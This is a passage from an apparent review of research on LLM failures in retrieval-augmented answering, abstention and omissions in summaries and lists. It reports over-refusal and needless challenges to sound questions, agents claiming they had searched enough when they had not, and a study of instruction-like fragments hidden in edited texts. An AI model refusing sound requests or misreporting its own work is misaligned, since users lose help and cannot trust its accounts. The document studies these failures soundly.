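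The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 80%", comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends heavily on the use of a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. One of this model's 11 scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which lowered the harmonic mean sharply. With an ordinary average of the same scores, the drop is about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper reports a drop of 38%, and an ordinary average gives 29%.

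Added text might lower a model's accuracy because of its length or its content. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separated the two effects by adding a single clause to school maths problems. Filler without numbers had no measurable effect, filler with a number lowered accuracy by five to seven percentage points, and an irrelevant clause that read like part of the story lowered it by about ten. In such short problems, the harm came from what the clause seemed to mean rather than from its length.

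Near-identical distractors reduce accuracy the most, though some experiments make the question impossible to answer. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to find a code in its prompt. Decoys labelled "backup code" did not reduce accuracy. Decoys that repeated the target sentence with another number reduced it to 67% with one decoy and 33% with two. But if only the number differs, nothing in the prompt shows which sentence is correct. Guessing would be right 50% and 33% of the time, and with about 15 trials per figure, the results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

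Look-alike passages are also common in search results. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that a small share of them causes much of the damage in long prompts.

Attempts to remove distracting text have had partial success. *EXCISE* (2026) looks for the sentence that most strongly supports a model's current answer to a medical question and blocks it. When a distracting sentence had changed the answer from right to wrong and the case contained one other irrelevant remark, *EXCISE* blocked the distracting sentence 54% to 80% of the time.

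### Challenging a sound question

All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a program that replied "that makes no sense" to everything would get a perfect score. A test that can detect excessive scepticism needs sound questions too. For matched pairs like those in RPCBench, two measures are useful:

false-challenge rate = (sound requests challenged) / (all sound requests)

paired discrimination = (pairs in which only the flawed request is challenged) / (all pairs)

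A model that challenges everything has a paired discrimination of zero, and so does a model that challenges nothing. The model that challenges everything also has a false-challenge rate of 100%. The 11 models in RPCBench averaged 49.05% on paired discrimination. They missed half of the flaws but almost never reported one that did not exist.

Telling a model to be more sceptical can make it object to sound questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) instructed two small, older models to challenge false premises. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, then objected to a sound question by claiming that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although it is one. The study also tried limiting the challenges to questions that a small classifier had flagged as suspect.

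| Test | Flawed requests challenged or declined | Sound requests challenged or declined |
|---|---|---|
| *RPCBench*, 11 models | 49% | 0.55% |
| *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, on-device model | 31% | 0.7% |
| *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Llama-3.1-8B told to challenge | 74% | 57% |
| The same, only for suspect questions | 42% | 14% |
| *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Qwen2.5-7B told to challenge | 76% | 78% |
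| The same, only for suspect questions | 41% | 16% |

The rate of false challenges matters more than it may appear, because most requests are sound. Suppose 50 requests in 1,000 contain a false premise. At the RPCBench rates, a model would catch about 25 of them and wrongly challenge about five of the other 950. Llama-3.1-8B, when told to challenge, would catch 37 but wrongly challenge about 540, so its users would soon learn to ignore its objections.

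Test developers also have to make sure that their nonsense sentences are meaningless. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) separates sentences with no possible interpretation from odd ones that make sense in the right context. A model that challenges the odd ones makes the same mistake that Davis suspected in GPT-3.

The paired design would also work for testing needless clarification. The experimenter could ask about "the cleaning contract" once when the folder contains two cleaning contracts and once when it contains only one. If the model asks which contract the employee means, the question is helpful when there are two but wastes her time when there is one.

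### Fewer failures, or better hidden ones?

Because the questions changed along with the models, these experiments don't show whether greater fluency has made irrelevant answers rarer but harder to spot. Nobody would act on GPT-3's claim about rainbows, whereas a scoring system for "fiduciary intensity" could end up in a board paper. But Lacker's questions were obviously absurd, while Gostev wrote his to sound professional, so they were more likely to get plausible answers.

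BullshitBench compares old and new models fairly by asking them the same questions. On these questions, newer models generally accept nonsense less often, though the improvement is uneven. The scores don't measure whether the remaining failures have become more convincing, because the graders did not record whether a reader would have noticed them. The rerun by Potts and Sudhof has the same limitation, since no users saw the newer models' replies.

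Plausible irrelevant answers can also make up a larger share of failures while becoming less common. Suppose an old model gives 60 obviously irrelevant answers and 40 plausible ones per 1,000 requests, and a new model gives 5 and 20. The plausible share of failures doubles from 40% to 80%, but users receive half as many plausible irrelevant answers. This kind of change seems likely because obvious failures are the easiest for developers to find and fix. None of these experiments shows that plausible irrelevant answers have become more common in absolute terms.

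Some evidence suggests that stronger models may do worse on particular tasks. One example is the link between memorised riddles and wrong answers, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had both the highest overall score and the smallest drop on altered riddles. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) hid harmless instruction-like fragments, such as hints about format or language, in texts that models had to translate or edit, and reported that larger models were worse at ignoring them. *CogBattery* (2026) found the opposite on a text version of the Stroop test, in which a colour word conflicts with the colour to be named. Conflicting words lowered the models' accuracy from 93% to 56%, compared with a drop from 98% to 93% for people, but models with at least 27 billion parameters were much closer to the human result.

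## Experiments on answers built from retrieved documents

Unlike distractor experiments, which add text to the prompt, experiments on retrieval misses remove the passage that answers the question. Researchers ask the same question with and without that passage and record whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. Why a search might miss the passage doesn't matter here, because the experimenter decides what goes into the prompt.

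### How to remove an answer

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) compares ways of making evidence insufficient, using the example question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director, and another gives his year of birth, 1969. The experimenter can delete the second passage, replace it with one about the film's awards, or keep both passages and ask where Bong was born instead.

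Each method can leave clues unrelated to whether the passages answer the question, so a program could do well on the test without understanding the passages. In one dataset, choosing the version with more passages identifies the sufficient one in 89% of pairs. In another, where the experimenters had replaced a passage, a formula that only compared words was right in 94% of pairs.

The clues are weaker when the insufficient passage is similar to the question. In a third dataset, word overlap separated answerable questions from unrelated ones in 99% of pairs, but the figure fell to 57% when people had written the unanswerable question while looking at the passage. Real searches that miss the needed passage tend to produce this harder case, because they select passages that resemble the question.

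### When are the documents enough?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) gave a definition that later experiments build on. A question and a set of documents have sufficient context if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the documents.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example of how a passage can be relevant to a question but insufficient to answer it. The question is which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one about what a 404 error means and what causes it is highly relevant but insufficient.

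Applying the definition does not require knowing the right answer, so a program can do it while a user waits. For the same reason, documents can be sufficient even if they are wrong or out of date. The first amendment to the cleaning contract, for example, counts as sufficient context because it gives a clear answer.

Joren and colleagues had people judge whether the documents gave sufficient context to answer the question in 115 difficult cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with them on 93%. Checking only whether the correct answer appeared in the documents matched the human labels in 81% of cases. The researchers then used Gemini to label about 1,450 questions from three datasets. In MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, only 45% had sufficient context.

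The study tested models from mid-2024, so its results describe an older generation. On a small set of difficult questions labelled by people, the models declined to answer 50% to 73% of those with insufficient context and answered 15% to 40% wrongly. Even with sufficient context, the best models had error rates of 14% to 16%. On the larger datasets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from memory and others from lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the documents supplied one of several facts needed and the model supplied the rest from memory.

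Models also declined to answer less often when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is welcome, since the documents often contained the answer.

Rashtchian and Juan report that wrong answers from Gemma, an open model, rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. The first figure covers all the questions in a dataset, while the second covers only questions whose documents lacked the information needed to answer them, and those questions may well be harder. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the increase the documents caused.

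### One missing page

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, avoided this problem by asking each model the same questions with different sets of pages. Their dataset has 15,000 questions that people wrote about real PDFs, including financial reports, research papers and manuals. Annotators marked the pages that support each answer. Nine models answered 1,452 test questions, once with the marked pages and once with the three pages that a search ranked highest.

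The chart questions came from single-page documents, so the search could not miss a page. For the other questions, the search found every marked page in 886 cases and missed at least one in 153. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra fell by 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points when the search found every marked page, and by 35 to 39 points when it missed at least one.

The overall scores don't show this difference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% with the marked pages and 74.9% with the search, and most of the drop came from the roughly 15% of non-chart questions where the search missed a page. The product therefore works nearly as well as it could on most questions and very badly on about one in seven, and users cannot tell which questions will go badly.

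Searches are more likely to miss needed pages when a question requires several of them. One of the search models found 85% of the marked pages when the answer was on a single page, but 70% when it was spread over two or more.

The scores do not show how the models failed. A partly correct answer earned half credit, but the grading had no separate category for declining to answer. Some of the 35 to 39 points may therefore come from cases where a model admitted that the answer was not on the page.

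Two older models had a different weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9, even when the search found every marked page. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. The loss disappeared on single-page documents, which suggests that the extra pages interfered.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, looked inside small open models for the cause of similar errors. When an answer was wrong, the model had often relied on passages that resembled the question only superficially.

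### Off-topic passages and near misses

A model may be more likely to decline when the documents are obviously useless. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B with three true but off-topic passages alongside each question. The model abstained in all 147 runs. The same model was correct 83.7% of the time when it was given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, so it had declined many questions it could have answered.

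The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information", so abstaining was the right response. But the rule also lowered its accuracy in ordinary use, when the search returned something relevant. Accuracy with normally retrieved passages was 77.6%, about six points lower than from memory. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers from memory but replied "Not enough information" when given retrieved passages. The evidence is narrow because the study tested a single small model, and the 147 runs covered only 37 different questions about well-known subjects.

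Chen and colleagues gave a similar instruction to 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, but their insufficient passages were mostly related to the question. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions that the passages could not answer. They also refused up to 29.7% of those that the passages could answer. The models differed from Fasolino's, so the difference in passages may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, perfect abstention on off-topic text is weak evidence of how a model will behave when retrieval misses the needed document, since it typically returns related text instead.

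Fasolino's main experiment tested passages that were on topic but false, such as one that placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with clean passages, it failed 36% when one passage was false and 72% when all three were. Many of these failures were refusals. The model repeated the false detail in 11% of runs with one false passage and 15% with three, and in more than half of those cases it also gave no definite answer. A refusal therefore does not mean that the model has detected a false passage.

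### Three products and 18 gaps

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports a comparable test of three commercial products. The researchers collected one web page for each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and uploaded them all to each product. When they checked the pages, they found that 18 did not contain the answer. These gaps were unintentional, but the researchers kept the 18 affected questions as unanswerable ones, which they call canaries. They asked every question three times, which made 54 canary trials per product.

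All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. They disclose this and have released their logs so that others can check the results. Their product did not come first on their main score.

| Product | Canaries answered, of 54 | Correct canary answers | Questions declined overall | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 | 11.1% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 | 3.3% | 98.0% |
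| Gemini | 53 | 33 | 0.2% | 97.0% |

The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but Gemini almost never declined. CustomGPT.ai answered three of the 18 canaries and OpenAI four, a difference too small to matter. OpenAI's and Google's products had explicit instructions to decline when the pages lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's did not. The Gemini product ran a Flash model with minimal reasoning, so the result may not apply to Google's stronger models.

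Gemini was right in 33 of its 53 canary answers because the questions concern public facts that it had learned in training. The other 20 (38%) were wrong, compared with 3% of all its answers. According to do Rosario and colleagues, false answers should be more common in private collections, whose facts the model has not learned in training. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Excluding the canaries, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers, 98% of them with retrieved evidence, and Gemini gave 70, 100% of them with evidence. OpenAI's product did not provide comparable information. An answer can therefore be wrong even when evidence is attached, but these figures do not show that wrong answers are especially likely to have it, since Gemini attached evidence to practically every reply. The records also show only that the search returned something, not that it contained the answer.

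CustomGPT.ai seems to follow a different policy, usually declining when its search finds nothing. The evidence is that 89% of its refusals outside the canaries had no citations. Because this is a share of refusals, it doesn't show how often the product declined after an empty search. A refusal may also lack citations because it makes no claim that needs one, even if the search found documents.

### "Not found" and "does not exist"

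When a search misses the document it needs, the system may give a confident wrong answer, as the assistant did with "sixty days". It may instead report, accurately, that it found no notice clause in the documents it searched. But if it says that the contract has no notice clause, which is false, the employee might cancel without notice.

*SciExplore* (2026), a test of agents that search for scientific evidence, describes an agent asked to find mutations in a particular gene that were associated with amyloid deposits in the brain. When the first page of results showed no direct match, the agent concluded that no such evidence existed and stopped, without trying synonyms or looking in the catalogues of genetic studies. This single example does not show how common the mistake is.

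In the product test, a refusal was weak evidence that the documents lacked the answer. CustomGPT.ai declined 289 times on questions whose answer was in the uploaded pages and 45 times on canaries, so the collection contained the answer in 87% of its refusals. For OpenAI's product, the share was about 58%, calculated from the published percentages. These shares are high partly because only 18 of the 1,000 questions had no answer in the collection. A refusal would be more informative in a collection that lacked more of the answers.

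A citation does not rule out either error. The answer "sixty days" came with an accurate link. Links also cannot establish that something does not exist, only that the linked pages do not mention it.

Chen and colleagues point out that a semantic search always returns its top few passages, even when the answer isn't in the index. Someone searching the web or a company archive may therefore see a full page of results, none of which contains the answer.

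### Checking before answering

Developers can have the system check whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before the model answers. If they are not, the system can decline to answer or search again. The simplest rule is to decline whenever the check fails, but this loses the correct answers that models give despite insufficient passages.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. A simple statistical model used both to predict wrong answers, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions on one dataset, its accuracy on those questions was more than five points higher than with confidence alone. Gemma gained more than ten points on the same dataset when the system answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk,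 but it gained nothing on MuSiQue.

They also tried to train a small model, Mistral 7B, to decline questions by changing a fifth of its training answers to "I don't know". When the changed answers came from examples with insufficient context, the trained model declined 2.2% of the MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

Chen and colleagues built a check for whether retrieved passages are sufficient to answer a question, without using an answer. It adds three scores. The first two measure whether the passages cover each part of the question and whether any of them contains a possible answer. The third comes from the internal activity of a small language model as it reads the passages together. The total ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones in 83.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. GPT-6 Luna, when asked directly whether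 the passages were enough, reached 78.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the new check because Luna could answer only yes or no, which produced many ties.

Judging the retrieved passages without first generating an answer works better when the model cannot have seen the facts before. On a dataset of invented news, methods that generated an answer and then assessed it did barely better than chance. The model remained confident in answers that the passages did not support.

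The check, used as a gate in front of the 12 open models, reduced the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient cases from 86.1% to 78.3%. Whether the gate helps overall depends on how often the search fails. Suppose it fails on 150 of every 1,000 questions, roughly the rate in VELD-QA. The gate would then block about 19 answers based on insufficient passages and about 66 based on sufficient ones. At that rate, it would be worthwhile only if an unsupported answer did at least three and a half times as much harm as a needless refusal. If more than about 38% of questions lacked sufficient passages, the gate would block more unsupported answers than supported ones.

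No check of this kind would have stopped "sixty days", because the first amendment did answer the question.

### Searching again

An agent can search again after a poor result, which should find some of the documents it missed. Sourati and colleagues compared several such systems, all using GPT-5.4, with a single search that returned three pages. The table leaves out two systems that scored 4.5 and 12.9 points lower than the single search.

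| System | Change in accuracy | Cost, compared with one search |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoc | +3.5 points | 20 times |
| MDocAgent | +2.2 points | 2.6 times |
| DocLens | +2.1 points (not statistically reliable) | 66 times |
| LAD-RAG | +1.3 points (not statistically reliable) | 5 times |
| Reading the whole document | −2.0 points (not statistically reliable) | about 10 times |

GPT-5.4 gained 4.5 points when given the marked pages, so SimpleDoc appears to close most of the gap. But little of this is evidence that repeated searching works. MDocAgent has several agents examine the same three retrieved pages, so its gain comes from better reading. SimpleDoc can search up to three times, but it averaged only two model calls per question. It needs one call to rank the candidate pages and another to read them, so it probably rarely searched again.

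Giving a model whole documents removes the need for a search, and it helped the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 79.1% with whole documents, 74.9% with the search and 81.7% with the marked pages. Most of the weaker models did worse with whole documents than with three retrieved pages. This method also can't be used for a large archive.

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair runs that have already failed. If a sensible query returned nothing useful, the system rewords it and retrieves more documents. If the query was based on a wrong assumption, the system makes a new plan. It repaired about 12% to 23% of the failed runs, depending on the model and the agent, while running the agent again repaired 7% to 17%. The failures included errors in reasoning and formatting as well as in retrieval. The researchers also used an answer key to find the failed runs, which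 a user who receives a plausible answer doesn't have.

Agents often stop searching too early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in a simulated shop that steers them towards inferior products. In its hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, and each time it had stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. It bought a product that met the requirements, but the best one was further down the results. Agents frequently said they had searched enough, whether they succeeded or failed, so the claim is not reliable evidence that they had.

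*DoGBench* (2026) cites similar evidence from question answering. In an earlier test, search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. The paper also cites work suggesting that models may decide when to stop based on superficial signs, such as the number of turns, rather than on whether they have found the decisive fact.

More searching in the same direction may not help. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failures on this test to agents that never found a reliable search direction. When the same agent attempted a question five times, its queries had little in common by the third round. A single run therefore covers only some of the promising directions, and several runs may find documents that one long run would miss.

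Telling an agent to think differently may also not be enough. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) concerns searches for better research methods rather than for documents. Rewording the prompt changed where the agent began, but it still stopped after one shallow pass. An external program that rejected early stops made it continue, although in one run the extra work found nothing better.

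*Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a system that sets a condition for sufficient evidence before each research step. How much this helps depends on the condition. "Find a clause that states the notice period" would have ended the employee's search at the first amendment. With the condition "List every amendment and use the latest", the agent would have kept looking, but it would still have failed if the second amendment was missing from the index.

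## Experiments on omissions in summaries and lists

Even if the search returns both amendments to the cleaning contract, the assistant can leave one out of its answer. Researchers who study omissions usually give the model the complete source, so that any omission occurs during the writing rather than in an earlier search.

### Three ways a summary can go wrong

Suppose the employee asks for a half-page summary of the contract. The summary may add something that isn't in the contract, such as an insurance requirement. It may distort the contract's terms, for example by giving the ninety-day notice period as the deadline for complaints. Or it may leave out the automatic renewal clause.

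She can find the first two errors by checking each sentence of the summary against the contract. If no clause covers the subject, the model brought the claim in from elsewhere. If a clause covers it but differs from the summary, the model misread the clause. This check won't lead her to the renewal clause, because the summary doesn't mention it.

Checking whether a summary covers every sentence of its source flags far too much. A half-page summary of a twenty-page contract leaves out nearly everything, including the firm's registered address, and most of that is not a mistake because it didn't belong in the summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a source sentence as an omission if it is salient, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and the summary does not cover it. Anyone can check coverage by comparing the two texts, but judging salience requires knowing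 what the reader needs, and competent people may disagree about it.

Experimenters can avoid that judgement by deleting known lines from a text, or by asking for a list defined by an exact rule. This makes the results easy to score but makes the task less like writing an everyday summary.

### Finding the deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes submitted on GitHub. The prompts averaged only about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and a simple program could solve the task perfectly.

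The score is F1, as in SimpleQA Verified, because a model could list every deleted line by repeating the whole poem. Here F1 combines the share of deleted lines that the model lists with the share of its listed lines that were deleted.

The table shows the F1 scores, in per cent, of five of the 14 models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
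| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Reasoning raised the average by 7.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for Claude. It also added about 8,000 tokens of intermediate text per question, more than the whole prompt, possibly because the models were writing the document out again to compare the versions.

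Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered deletions force a model to keep stopping and starting, while it can copy out neighbouring deleted lines in a single run. The scoring may also contribute, because two wrongly listed lines lower F1 from 100% to 67% when only two lines are missing but hardly affect it when 50 are.

Three of the models also took a reversed test, in which the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code. The models found nearly all the insertions in the poems, with F1 scores of about 99.5%, while their scores for deleted lines of poetry ranged from 30% to 74%. This comparison exaggerates how much easier it is to detect inserted lines than deleted ones, because a line about Harry Potter looks out of place in an old poem even to someone who has never seen the original, while a poem may still read well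 after a line is deleted.

Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which these models use earlier text. As a model produces each token, it assigns a weight to every position in the text so far and draws most of its information from the positions with the highest weights. A deleted line has no position in the shortened copy, so the model cannot assign any weight to it there.

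To test this, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning), from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation, but the markers also make the task easier by showing how many lines are missing and where. The model then only has to look up what follows the preceding line in the original. A person would also do better with such markers. Even with them, Claude scored only 64.9% on code changes, so the lack of a position to attend to can't be the whole problem.

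AbsenceBench gives the model both versions of a text and tells it that lines may be missing. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can review a summary, which requires finding the important gaps among many harmless ones.

### Recognising an item and listing it

An employee who asks for every clause that mentions termination needs a complete list. An exam's answer key must also be complete, because a correct answer missing from it gets no marks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models write such lists with how well they judge single entries.

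In the simplest task, the model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "has at least eight letters". It had to either list all the words that satisfied the rule or answer yes or no for one word at a time. The rules leave no ambiguity about which words belong on the list.

With reasoning off, the models judged better than they listed. In the Qwen2.5 family, the F1 score for listing rose from 0.26 for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) to 0.48 for the largest (72 billion), while the score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77. The gap fell from 0.34 to 0.29. With numbers and rules such as "is even", the models judged almost perfectly but scored only 0.66 to 0.79 for listing.

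Some of these errors are wrong words added to the lists rather than correct words left out. In a follow-up with the 7-billion-parameter model, the correct lists averaged 4.9 words, while the model's lists averaged between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on the version and the prompt. Since the model's lists were too long and still scored about 0.4, they must have included at least as many wrong words as they left out correct ones. The smallest model often listed words that were not among the 15.

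GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 had smaller gaps, and a little reasoning nearly removed them.

| Model | Listing, no reasoning | Judging, no reasoning | Listing, with reasoning | Judging, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

Chen and colleagues think reasoning lets the model apply the rule to each word in turn before it writes the list. Even for the smallest model, the lists scored 0.999 when they instead asked it to write the rule as a short program and ran the program on the 15 words.

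Both remedies need a compact rule, which many useful lists lack. Another task was to write tests that accept every correct solution to a programming problem and reject the wrong ones. On this task, reasoning cut Opus 4.8's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not help GPT-5.1. Many test sets rejected correct programs because the model had miscalculated what a program should return, which is a confident inaccuracy rather than an omission.

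Asking several times and combining the answers did not solve the problem either. In one experiment, the Qwen models wrote ten lists for each question, and the ten lists together contained at most 55% of the correct entries. After the models removed the entries they judged wrong, the combined list was no better overall than a single list.

### Reviewing a finished list

A second model could review a list before anyone uses it. Chen and colleagues tested this with 240 lists of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each list came in three versions: one unchanged, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words removed. The reviewing model had to say which words to remove and which to add.

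| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Planted omissions recovered | Words added to each unchanged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong words but recovered only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. The largest model recovered more but also proposed more than five additions to lists that needed none. Some of those additions may have been good synonyms, because the scoring counts any word missing from WordNet as wrong, and WordNet is incomplete.

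Omissions are harder to catch than wrong entries because a reviewer can check each word on the list, but has to think of a missing word before it can check it. Even a reviewer that never misjudges a word cannot certify that a list is complete unless it checks everything that is not on it. Knowing how many entries there should be helps a little. An employee who knows that the parties amended the contract twice can see that a summary with one amendment is incomplete, but she still has to find out what the other amendment changed.

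GPT-5.1 recovered 64% of the omissions in the task with 15 words and a rule, where the reviewer could see every candidate, and 57% in the synonym lists, far more than the smaller Qwen models. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete lists in the first task and 84% in the second, so it would often have proposed something whether or not a word was missing. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted these false-alarm rates from the detection rates.

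| Task | Error | Detected | False alarms on unchanged lists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and a rule | Wrong entry | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 points |
| Words and a rule | Omission | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 points |
| Synonyms | Wrong entry | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 points |
| Synonyms | Omission | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 points |

For words and a rule, subtracting the false alarms narrows the gap between the two kinds of error from 31 points to 21. The remaining 9.2 points for omissions could be due to chance. For synonyms, subtracting the false alarms widens the gap from 29 points to 48.

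Subtracting false alarms from recovered omissions seems too harsh on GPT-5.1. To recover an omission, it had to name a word that the researchers had removed, but any addition to a complete list counted as a false alarm. Random additions would seldom include the missing synonym, so the negative figure does not mean that GPT-5.1 did worse than guessing. It does mean that users learn little from the fact that GPT-5.1 suggested an addition, and have to check each one.

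Review can make a list shorter without making it more complete. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that writes school test questions, where an adversarial review stage checked each answer key. From round to round, wrong entries became rarer and omissions more common. Among the failed questions, the grading system attributed 316 to omissions in the key and 33 to wrong entries. But when the same system graded the failed questions again, it confirmed only a quarter of its verdicts, so this ratio is at best a rough indication.

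Omissions in a list can also carry over into another model if developers use the list as an answer key for training. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to name a number that fits a description, and rewarded it whenever its answer was in the key. The model reached 97.2% accuracy with a complete key, and 95.3% with a key that another model had written and that contained about 93% of the correct numbers. The training record would not have revealed this small loss, because answers missing from the key are recorded as wrong.

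### Hospital summaries

Doctors increasingly receive summaries of patient records from language models, and studies in which clinicians checked such summaries have found omissions more often than unsupported statements. In one of two studies cited by Lin and colleagues, Kahl and colleagues (2026) found 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements in 147 summaries. In the other, Williams and colleagues (2025) found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits and unsupported statements in 42%. Their figures are not comparable because the first study counted errors and the second counted summaries with at least one error.

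A hospital can look for omissions systematically only if it has some record of what matters. As this record, Lin and colleagues used summaries that clinicians had written before language models were in wide use. They collected notes from 5,000 admissions to a large academic hospital, 2.9 million sentences in total, and had GPT-5-mini mark which sentences were reflected in the clinician's summary. They then trained a smaller model to predict these marks from the notes alone.

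For a new patient, this model ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a clinician is to include it in a summary. A language model then checks whether the machine-written summary covers each of the top 100 sentences, and any it misses become candidate omissions.

Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates as clinically meaningful, or 5.6 per summary, and both confirmed 71, or 2.8 per summary. When GPT-5-mini judged importance in place of the trained model, at least one clinician confirmed 3.3 per summary and both confirmed 0.7.

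The rate of 5.6 omissions per summary is about 18 times the earlier rate of 46 omissions in 147 summaries. The summaries and standards differed, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the difference comes from the method. But clinicians who note what is missing from a summary have to think of each item themselves, while these clinicians only had to answer yes or no to a sentence on the screen. The earlier figure may therefore be much too low.

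The figure of 5.6 is uncertain. The true number could be higher, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates per summary. Lin and colleagues did not measure what share of all omissions their method finds, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. The number could also be too high. Each candidate came with a short explanation by a language model, and the review included no sentences that were plainly unimportant or already covered, so nobody knows how readily the clinicians would have approved those. The count is also not very exact, because the two clinicians agreed on only half of the omissions that either of them confirmed.

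Old summaries are also an imperfect standard. If clinicians at this hospital tended to omit a patient's living situation, for example, the model would learn to omit it too.

### Software bug reports

In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in a technical field. They had Llama 3.2, an older open model, summarise 80 bug reports for Mozilla's software under three headings: the steps that reproduce the bug, what happens, and what should happen. They instructed it not to invent anything and to write "Not specified" where the report lacked the information. Three of the researchers labelled 47.9% of the resulting segments incomplete and 12.3% fabricated.

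The prompt included an instruction not to invent anything but none to be complete, which may explain part of the difference. The limit of 90 or 180 tokens per summary, depending on the setting, may explain some more. Ninety tokens is roughly 70 words for all three headings, so the model would have had to leave out some steps from a long list.

The researchers also planted errors in the summaries and trained models to detect them. The best model correctly identified 95% of additions and 89% of changes in the order of steps, but only 38% of removals. Even after training on thousands of examples, it showed much the same imbalance as the untrained reviewers of synonym lists.

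### Changing the source to test the summary

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) look for omissions by changing a fact in the source and measuring whether the summary becomes less probable, rather than by searching the summary for the fact.

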